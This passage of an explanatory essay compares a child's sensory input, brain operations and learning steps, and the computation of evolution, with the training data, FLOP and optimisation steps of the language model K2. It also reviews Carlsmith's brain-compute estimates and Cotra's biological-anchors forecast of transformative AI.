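In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human senses gather about a billion bits a second, while people act at only about 10 bits a second. One of their examples is a skilled typist who types 120 words a minute, or 10 letters a second at five letters a word. Each letter of English text carries only about one bit of information because the earlier letters make it easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The sensory estimate is higher than LeCun's figure for the optic nerve because it describes the signal at the sense organs, mainly in the light-sensitive cells of the eye.

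In 16,000 waking hours, a billion bits a second adds up to 7.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, while 10 bits a second adds up to only 72 million bytes. The table compares several measures of a four-year-old's experience to the size of K2's uncompressed training text.

| What is counted | Child to age four | K2 | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, at Frank's average rate | 27 million | 11.6 trillion | K2, 430,000 times |
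| Signals at the sense organs, 1 billion bits/s | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 6.2 × 10¹³ bytes | Child, 120 times |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 160 million bits/s | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 6.2 × 10¹³ bytes | Child, 19 times |
| Optic nerves, 10 million bits/s | 7.2 × 10¹³ bytes | 6.2 × 10¹³ bytes | About equal |
| Optic nerves, 1 million bits/s | 7.2 × 10¹² bytes | 6.2 × 10¹³ bytes | K2, 9 times |
| Behaviour, 10 bits/s | 7.2 × 10⁷ bytes | 6.2 × 10¹³ bytes | K2, 860,000 times |

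The behavioural rate is a poor measure of how much a child learns, because it describes moment-to-moment choices, and a child can learn something without acting on it until weeks later. But the low rate shows that people use very little of their sensory input at any moment, which is a reason to doubt that every byte entering the eye adds to what a child knows.

### Redundant and unpredictable input

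A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes by LeCun's method. 72 billion bytes of text would hold about 13 billion words, many times more than anyone hears in a lifetime. Most visual input varies more than a blank wall does, but each moment still looks very much like the one before.

LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text and, according to Le, considers this an advantage. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting one part of its data from another, as a language model does with the next token, so the parts must be related. Because a ball looks much the same from one moment to the next, a learner can discover that objects persist and move along smooth paths. It could discover nothing like this in random noise, which has no redundancy. Redundant data can therefore be useful, but the number of bytes is still a poor measure of how much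 a learner can learn from it, since the thousandth hour of watching balls roll adds as many bytes as the first and teaches much less.

Some visual detail has the opposite problem of being unpredictable. The Next Web gives the example of a camera panning across a room. A system predicting the next image cannot know what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average of the possibilities. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that a learner should discard the details it cannot predict and instead predict a simplified description of the scene. If he is right, a good learner discards many of the bytes his comparison relies on.

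The comparison depends on what share of the visual bytes is as useful as bytes of text. At LeCun's rate, the four-year-old would match K2 if that share were only about 5 percent. If it were 0.01 percent, K2 would be ahead by a factor of more than 500. Without a way to measure usefulness, a total in bytes cannot show which learner has had more to learn from.

### Blind children

Children born blind learn to talk, although their first words often come somewhat later. LeCun's method counts no bytes from their eyes. The two hearing nerves together have about 60,000 fibres. At 10 bytes a second per fibre, they would deliver 3.5 × 10¹³ bytes by age four, about 3 percent of what he calculates for sight. Yet blind children do not lag far behind sighted ones in most things they learn, as they should if knowledge depended closely on the number of bytes.

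A commenter on the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly thinks that any comparison between human senses and training data should include blind and deafblind people. Their abilities are evidence against explaining human intelligence mainly by the abundance of sensory data. The argument is strong against the claim that intelligence requires sight, but weaker against the claim that it requires sensory experience in general, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around, and learns what happens when a cup falls.

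The same commenter notes that a comparison with sighted people should include the images in a model's training data. This doesn't affect K2, which Moonshot trained only on text. Many other leading models also train on images or video, so counting only their text would leave out many bytes.

### Words in context

Counting words has the opposite fault, since it leaves out everything that surrounds speech. A toddler may hear "cup" while reaching for one, see where the speaker is looking, and get the cup by repeating the word. Houghton and colleagues warn that comparing a model's tokens with a person's can mislead, because people encounter language in a rich setting while a language model receives only the text. Frank's possible explanations for the data gap include sensory experience, social interaction, and what evolution built into the brain before birth.

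For context alone to close the gap, a child would need to learn as much from one heard word as K2 learns from 116,000 written words. That is hard to believe of most words, especially as many come with little helpful context. A child overhears some of them in conversations between adults, and others refer to things that are out of sight, as Frank observes. Some of the benefit could come from hours when nobody speaks. A child who has already learned what cups do has less left to learn on hearing the word "cup".

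Written text also has advantages over speech. Much of what a toddler hears is familiar phrases about meals and shoes, while K2's training data includes explanations of subjects that no toddler hears about. When Feng and colleagues trained small language models on transcripts from head-mounted cameras, the models' grammar improved with more data, but they learned almost nothing measurable about how the world works. One heard word may be as useful as many written words for learning what a cup is, but less useful than one written word for learning chemistry.

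## Counting a childhood: brain operations and learning steps

Words and bytes measure a learner's input but not how much processing it does. K2 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining. We can calculate a comparable total for a person by multiplying an estimate of the brain's speed in FLOP/s by the number of seconds the person has lived. Estimates of that speed range over at least four orders of magnitude. At a common middle estimate, K2's pretraining took about as many operations as three human brains perform in 32 years.

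### What it means to give a brain a speed in FLOP/s

A brain does not add or multiply floating-point numbers, so nobody can count its FLOP directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead asks what speed would be enough for a computer to do every mental task a brain can do. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge over the river is made of steel. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer, but an engineer could work out how many bricks would be enough to do the same job. If 100,000 bricks would be enough, a better design might still need far fewer.

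A figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore means that a computer of that speed could match a brain with enough memory and the right software, which may be very hard to create. It does not mean that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or that a slower computer could not match it.

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts, but his training is in philosophy, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus.

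### Counting signals across synapses

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to imitate the signals between nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes along a fibre that branches to thousands of other neurons. At each connection, or synapse, a spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. This effect is stronger at some synapses than others, much as the weights in an artificial network differ in size.

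The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith takes the average neuron to fire between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second

In the simplest model, each signal takes 1 FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to a running total for the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal because the effect of a real spike rises and fades over time and a simple model may leave out other things that matter. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁵ in the middle.

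Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith chose a lower rate mainly because spikes use energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may also overstate the average, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of the range would rise to 10¹⁸.

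A computer imitating the brain would also have to work out when each neuron fires. The cost depends on how much detail this requires:

- A very simple artificial neuron, recalculated 100 times a second, needs about 100 FLOP/s, or 10¹³ for the whole brain.
- A simplified biological model by Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about 10¹⁷.

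Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, so he uses it for the top of his range.

An experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues in 2020 points to a much higher number. They trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Only a large network with seven layers did this accurately, and by Carlsmith's estimate it used about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Imitating all 100 billion neurons this way would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulation, a small network with one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith finds the result interesting but gives it little weight, partly because a network smaller than the seven-layer one might also work. He adds that predicting a system, such as a hurricane, can take far more computation than the system usefully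 performs.

A fair comparison with a training run must also count the brain's operations for learning, since learning took 4 of the 6 FLOP that K2 used per weight and token. Carlsmith includes learning in his range. In one common model, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons it connects, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change. He thinks 1 to 100 FLOP per signal would probably cover learning as well, but calls this one of his largest uncertainties because nobody knows how the brain learns.

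No one has been able to check these estimates by building a working copy of even a tiny brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet at the time of Carlsmith's report, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A lack of computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle, so the failure is better evidence of how little researchers know about neurons than of how many FLOP/s a neuron needs.

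### Estimates by other methods

Carlsmith compares this range with three other kinds of estimate in a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020). One starts from a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations a second would be enough to replace the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The brain is a thousand to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain. Scaling up from newer neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

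Another estimate starts from software that recognizes photographs. One such program uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognize about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposes that matching their accuracy would take 100 times as many operations, and that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. These assumptions put the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls them "very made-up", and other values he considers plausible give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate's agreement with the mechanistic range therefore only weakly supports that range.

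The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary FLOP erase bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP a second. The limit is not strict, because the brain may work in ways that erase fewer bits, but several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

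The last method is based on how quickly signals move around the brain. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, roughly compared the brain with a graphics chip that runs at up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and found that the chip moves information at least as well. The brain might therefore need no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts used a different measure of communication and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

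Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He finds the arguments for numbers below his range more convincing than those for numbers above it. One is that his method would overestimate the speed of a computer. Counting every switching transistor in a chip as an operation would give far more than the chip's actual FLOP/s, because a single multiplication uses many transistors.

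### From a speed to a lifetime

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At Carlsmith's central speed, the total by that age is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

His range of speeds gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶. The table shows how many 32-year lifetimes would match the example run and Grok 4's training run, the largest known at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Assumed speed of the brain | Total in 32 years | K2 | Grok 4 |
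|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 300 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10²³ FLOP | 30 lifetimes | 5,000 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 lifetimes | 500 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3% of a lifetime | 5 lifetimes |
| 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1/700,000 of a lifetime | 1/4,000 of a lifetime |

The age at which the count stops matters much less than the estimate of the brain's speed. The central total is about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP by age four and about 5.7 × 10²³ by 18, so even the total at four is within a factor of eight of the 32-year figure. Estimates of the brain's speed could change the total by a factor of 10,000 within Carlsmith's main range alone.

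The human total may be smaller. Christiano's comparison suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, which makes a lifetime 10²³ FLOP at most. K2 was also trained only on text, while much of a person's brain is used for seeing, moving and keeping the body running. If about a tenth of the brain handles language, the language share of a lifetime is 10²³ FLOP at the central speed and 10²² at the lower one. K2 would then have used 30 to 300 times as many operations as the part of the brain that does the most similar work. But K2 also writes programs and solves mathematical problems, for which people use much more than their language areas.

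The gap in operations is still far smaller than the gap in words. K2's training text equals 116,000 childhoods of 100 million words, but K2 used only about seven times as many operations as a child's brain performs by age 13, which is about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at the central speed. The gap is smaller because the brain performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word heard, roughly 16,000 times the 2.6 × 10¹¹ that K2 used for every word of training text. Not all of that processing is devoted to the word, since the brain is also doing many other things between words. Comparing only the amount of text therefore gives a difference of five orders of magnitude, while comparing operations may give hardly any.

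### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his estimates to forecast when AI might transform the world. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, defined a transformative model as one that, with many copies running, would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many FLOP training such a model would take with 2020 methods. She then projected when a developer could afford to train one, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.

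Nobody knew how many FLOP would be enough, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. Each estimate, or anchor, has its own distribution and a weight for how plausible she found it. Epoch AI summarized them in 2022:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
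| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | – | 10% |

The anchors for brain-sized networks get most of the weight. They are based on a model that does about as much computation as a brain to process the same amount of experience, and they use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. The length of the tasks matters because a learner that finds out within seconds whether it did well can get through many more examples than one that waits months.

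Quoted totals for the lifetime anchor range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸. The lowest is Carlsmith's central speed multiplied by 32 years. Epoch AI gives about 10²⁷ as Cotra's starting figure and 10²⁸ as her median after adjustments. Even the starting figure is ten times what the top of Carlsmith's main range would give, so it probably allows for something besides the brain's operations, though Epoch AI does not specify what in its summary.

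Cotra had two reasons for thinking the starting figure was still too low. Human inventions are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts, so an artificial learner would probably need more operations than a brain. The unadjusted estimate also implied a substantial chance that a training run as large as the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, could already have produced a transformative model. If so little computation were enough, companies would have had an enormous incentive to build one.

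Training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2022. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ that year, and GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ a year later. Neither had effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so the simple product was too low as a forecast of transformative AI, as Cotra had expected. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, could still be right, because PaLM may have used as many operations as a human lifetime but learned less from each of them. Or the brain may be faster than that, and PaLM may have fallen well short of a lifetime.

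Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁸ is harder to compare with later runs because it assumes the methods of 2020. If algorithms have since become three times as efficient each year, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4 in 2025 would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, well above her median. If efficiency had grown by the 30 percent a year that Cotra expected, the equivalent would be only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

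The threefold rate comes from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to the post, Cotra's median date for transformative AI, about 2050, is roughly twenty years too late. It praises her for predicting that progress would come mainly from more computation, and finds that she was close on how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. Her main mistake was about algorithms. She had relied on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the number of operations needed to match a 2012 program fell by a factor of 44 over seven years. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like this. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

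Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation (the number of operations, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of about 230. The analyst John Crox put the updated growth figures into a later version of Cotra's model and got 2030 as the date for artificial general intelligence.

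The biological totals affected the forecast date less than their prominence suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days would barely change the forecast. Rapid growth in computation also reduces the effect of an error in the estimated requirement. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, raising the requirement a thousandfold delays the forecast by about three years. At 3.6-fold a year, the delay is more than five years. The forecast's record therefore offers little evidence about whether a human lifetime is the right comparison for a training run. The forecast gave that comparison only 5 percent of the weight, and its largest known error did not concern it.

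### Counting learning steps

Measured in learning steps, a training run looks small next to a childhood. Pope estimates that the brain updates itself about twice a second, or a little over 1.2 billion times in 20 years. That is more than 5,000 times the number of optimization steps in K2's pretraining, which had about 231,000. Llama 3.1 405B had a little over a million steps, roughly a thousandth of the brain's number.

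Pope's rate is a rough assumption, but the brain takes more learning steps than K2 even at much lower rates. One update a minute would give 10.5 million steps in 20 years, or 45 times K2's number. The brain would have to update less than once every 45 minutes to take fewer steps than K2.

It is less clear that the brain has updates to count, because different parts of learning happen at different speeds and nothing seems to work like the single update at the end of a batch. Carlsmith describes short-term changes at synapses that last from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds, and others that depend on differences of a few milliseconds in the timing of spikes. Some chemical signals take seconds or longer to act, and changes in gene activity take minutes. New connections form more slowly still. In one study of adult mice, 3 to 5 percent of the tiny outgrowths that receive signals from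 other neurons appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

Counting changes to individual connections avoids the need for a brain-wide step, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a change. K2 has about a trillion weights, so its 231,000 steps make at most 2.3 × 10¹⁷ individual changes. If every signal across a human synapse altered it slightly, there would be up to 6 × 10²³ changes in 20 years, millions of times as many as in K2. If only the growth and loss of connections counted, and 4 percent of 10¹⁴ human synapses turned over every two weeks, as in the mice, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁵ changes over the same period, around a hundredth of K2's number.

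The steps also differ enormously in how much experience goes into them. Each K2 step draws on 67 million tokens, or about 50 million words, which a child would take nearly eleven years to hear at the Denver average. A child hears about a fifth of a word in the half second between two of Pope's brain updates. If Moonshot had used smaller batches and updated the weights after every 4,096 tokens, the same text would have given 3.8 billion steps, three times Pope's total for 20 years. But training would have been impractically slow, because each step has to wait for the one before.

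Even so, the number of steps, unlike the number of tokens, shows how often a learner can build on what it has just learned. A child who learns a word at breakfast can use it to understand a sentence at lunch. By contrast, K2's weights stay the same while it processes a batch, so what it learns from one document cannot help it with another until the next step.

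## Counting evolution: brain operations and generations

Evolution used no training text, but researchers can still estimate its operations and learning steps, as they do for a childhood. The operations are those of animals' nervous systems, and the steps are generations, each of which gave natural selection another chance to change a species. The best-known estimate of the operations is 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as many as K2 used in pretraining. Other estimates range from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰, mainly because people disagree about which activity to count. The number of generations since human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is close to K2's number of optimization steps, but the match depends heavily on the batch size Moonshot chose.

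### Every nervous system since the first neurons

The figure of 10⁴¹ is the highest anchor in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She multiplied the time since the first neurons appeared by the number of operations that all living animals perform in a second. Almost all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals diverged from other complex organisms. The TimeTree database dates that divergence to about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶. She also mentions a figure of about a billion years, but using it would raise the total by less than a factor of two.

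For the operations per second she began with nematodes, a large group of mostly tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive today. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumed 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm, so 10²¹ nematodes perform about 10²⁵ FLOP every second. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform almost as many, 7 × 10²⁴. But humans have been this numerous only very recently, while tiny animals have probably been abundant for most of the period. Cotra therefore assumed that the average ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, with 10²¹ alive at any time:

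10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

At this rate, K2's pretraining used about as many operations as 0.3 seconds of evolution, and Grok 4's training run about as many as 50 seconds. Cotra made a similar comparison with AlphaStar, whose training used less than a second's worth. AlphaStar played a complicated strategy game well, but if operations alone determined ability, it should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably small and jellyfish-like. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, make the same point about GPT-4 and see it as a reason to distrust the whole approach. These comparisons are at least good evidence that evolution needed far more operations than gradient descent to produce some abilities.

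Cotra suggests two reasons for this. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals a habitat can support, which may be far more than selection needs. Survival is also a noisy test, since a well-adapted animal can die in a flood. She considers the estimate rough and writes that she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

### Checking the number of neurons

Ray (2018), in *How many neurons are there?*, estimated the number of neurons on Earth by multiplying the population of each major group of animals by a typical number of neurons. For soil nematodes, Ray used a study of 12 sites around the world, which found an average of about 9,900 worms per kilogram of dry soil. Allowing for deeper soil, this gave 3 × 10²⁰ worms on land. Surveys of the ocean floor added 9 × 10¹⁹ small animals, mostly nematodes. Assuming 302 neurons each, the number in *C. elegans*, these animals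 have about 1.2 × 10²³ neurons in total. A less conservative count gave 7.7 × 10²³. Small land animals such as insects, springtails and mites add 1 to 2 × 10²³, and fish add 4 × 10²² to 1.4 × 10²³. Ray's overall range is 10²³ to 10²⁴.

Cotra's 10²¹ worms would have 3 × 10²³ neurons, well within this range. But this check covers only the number of neurons, not how many operations each performs. Cotra's nematode performs about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, while a human brain performs about 10,000 by Carlsmith's central estimate. If every neuron on Earth worked at the human rate, the total for evolution would rise to between 10⁴³ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

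Ray also estimated how many neurons have existed, measured in neuron-years (one neuron living for one year). The lower figure, about 10³², assumes that the number of neurons has stayed at today's level since insects appeared 470 million years ago. The higher figure, about 7 × 10³², assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals over the past 540 million years. At the nematode's rate of 33 FLOP/s per neuron, these come to 10⁴¹ and 7 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The agreement with Cotra suggests that the arithmetic is right, but both calculations project modern populations back over hundreds of millions of years.

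### The cost of an environment

Cotra wanted to know how much computation would be enough to produce human-level intelligence by repeating evolution. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that simulating the neurons would not be enough. A neuron's activity depends on what happens around the animal, so simulating a worm would also require simulating the soil it lives in. Sempere thinks this could add many orders of magnitude to the computation needed, but does not know how many.

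Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify the objection using two examples suggested by Sempere. The video game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and one detailed simulation of the atmosphere used a computer with a peak speed of about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Running these machines at full speed for as long as nervous systems have existed would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Minecraft or 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the atmosphere simulation, both negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

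This assumes that one copy of Minecraft would be enough for all 10²¹ animals. If each animal needed its own copy, the environments would require 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, 50 million times Cotra's total. A compromise would be to run one copy for each ten-metre by ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. That would take about 5 × 10¹² copies and add only a quarter to Cotra's total. But each square would contain around 200 million worms, which would have almost nothing to perceive in a world made of one-metre blocks.

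A blogger called Meandering Moose went much further, proposing to simulate atoms because evolution changes DNA and not neurons directly. The estimate starts with 10¹⁰ people of 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and its surroundings, and allows 1 FLOP per atom per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think 1 FLOP is much too low, since every atom affects others, but they also doubt that every atom in every body mattered to the evolution of intelligence. They tried for about 15 hours to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, and made little progress.

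However, it is reasonable to leave the environment out when comparing evolution with a training run, because K2's total also leaves out most of the computation that produced its environment, which was text. If people had written all 11.6 trillion words at 60 words a minute, with brains running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the writing would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times what K2 used to learn from it.

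### Allowing for luck

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weak evidence of how likely it was to evolve, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had. This is called an observation selection effect. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million suitable planets, someone who repeated Earth's history once with 10⁴¹ FLOP would almost certainly fail to produce it. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the AI researcher Ege Erdil concluded that allowing for this effect could raise Cotra's figure by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

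Erdil's reasoning relies on hard steps, which are developments so improbable that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires *N* such steps, the chance that all of them happen within a time *T* is roughly proportional to *T* to the power *N*. Giving one planet more time therefore raises the odds much more than adding planets does. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely, whereas doubling the number of planets only makes it twice as likely.

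Erdil took the odds from a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which one planet in about 10²⁰ produces a civilization that expands through space. The extra time needed to make success likely is then a factor of about

10^(20 ÷ *N*)

Hanson's best guess is six hard steps, which gives a correction factor of about 2,000. Four steps would give 100,000. He considers anything from three to twelve steps plausible, so the correction could be large or fairly small.

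Erdil also gave an argument for making no correction. In Hanson's model, hard steps that are completed in time tend to be spread evenly over a planet's history, so the most recent one on Earth would have happened about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved in the last 10 million years, they appeared too quickly to have been hard steps. Most of Cotra's total would then also be irrelevant, since all animals together performed only about 3 × 10³⁹ FLOP in those 10 million years. But the recent changes were possible only because animals already had complex brains, and it is harder to show that none of the earlier developments depended on luck.

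Luck affects how much computation someone should expect to need to repeat evolution's result, but not how many operations took place on Earth.

### Totals based on energy

Erdil separately estimated evolution's total without counting any animals. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of energy from the sun each year. At the Earth's temperature, that is enough to erase at most about 10⁴⁵ bits, given the minimum energy that physics requires for each erasure. Erdil then made several rough reductions:

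- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
- Evolution uses only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth.

He settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The estimate would fall to 10⁴³ with the largest reduction at every step and rise to 10⁴⁶ with the smallest. Scientists know the amount of sunlight well, but the result depends just as much on the guesses that follow.

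Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with human efficiency. They reasoned that a joule used by a person produces more computation than an average joule of sunlight falling on the Earth, so applying the human rate to all the energy would still give an upper bound. Their bound is 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the food the whole body needs. Their best guesses are lower, at about 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

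Both bounds are close to Cotra's figure, but they support it only weakly. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Multiplying by the energy the Earth absorbs in a billion years gives 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, more than three million times the higher bound. The calculation must therefore include a further reduction, or an error, that the written account does not explain.

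The largest recent estimate, by the physicist Seth Lloyd and his MIT colleague Michele Reilly in *Natural Intelligence* (2025), counts "bio-ops", elementary molecular changes with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. They divide the power that photosynthesis captures from sunlight, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts, by the energy of chemical bonds, which is one to three electronvolts for strong bonds and a tenth of that or less for weaker ones. This gives 10³³ to 10³⁵ bio-ops a second for all life on Earth. Life is about four billion years old, so the total is 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² bio-ops.

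*Life's Energy and Information* describes an earlier calculation by a researcher named Gorshkov, which estimated that all living things together process 10³⁵ bits a second. This calculation also started from photosynthesis, but it assumed that life computes as efficiently as physics allows. Because both methods depend on the energy of photosynthesis, their similar answers are not independent evidence.

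A bio-op is a much smaller unit than a FLOP. When a neuron fires, each of its synapses releases around 10,000 molecules, and Lloyd and Reilly count every release or binding. A human brain performs about 10¹⁹ bio-ops a second by their method, 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate in FLOP. Nerve signals also make up only a small part of the total, since most of the chemistry happens in plants, microbes and the rest of the body. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that even in a human, the brain's signals account for at most a few percent of all bio-ops.

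Comparing 10⁵⁰ bio-ops with K2's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be a mistake. An equivalent count for K2 would include every switch of every transistor in the chips that trained it. A human brain performs about 10²⁸ bio-ops in 32 years, so by this measure evolution's total is 10²² to 10²⁴ times that of a lifetime. Cotra's figures give a ratio of 10¹⁷. Lloyd and Reilly conclude that nature had a vastly larger training set than a language model, but they compare evolution's bio-ops, which measure processing, with the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits of text used to train the model, which measure data.

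| Estimate | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Computation from the Earth's energy, based on human efficiency | At most 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |
| Cotra | Nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Erdil, from energy | Computation that the Earth's energy could plausibly support | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
| Erdil, allowing for luck | Cotra's total with the largest correction for unlikely steps | 10⁴⁷ FLOP |
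| Lloyd and Reilly | Chemical changes in all life over four billion years | 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² bio-ops |
| Meandering Moose | A simulation of atoms in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ FLOP |

Cotra's estimate is the best one to compare with the brain and K2, because it counts the same kind of activity as the estimate for a human lifetime. It could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Even if it were a million times too high, evolution would still have used 30 billion times as many operations as K2's pretraining.

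### Generations as learning steps

Natural selection changes a population from one generation to the next, so a generation is the natural counterpart of an optimization step. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six to seven million years ago. At 25 years per generation, 6.5 million years is 260,000 generations, compared with about 231,000 steps in K2's pretraining. Both the date of the split and the generation time are uncertain. A split five million years ago with 30-year generations would give about 170,000 generations, while a split ten million years ago with 20-year generations would give 500,000.

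The number of generations since the first neurons is far less certain, because early ancestors left little evidence of how fast they reproduced. To set the length of a task in another part of her report, Cotra assumed that a typical generation in evolutionary history lasted 1 to 32 years, with an average of about 5. There have been 120 million generations since the first neurons if they averaged five years, and 600 million if they averaged one. The true number is probably higher, since the early ancestors were small and small animals tend to reproduce quickly. Ray notes that some nematodes live for only three days. Generations that short would bring the count to about 7 × 10¹⁰, or 300,000 times K2's number of steps.

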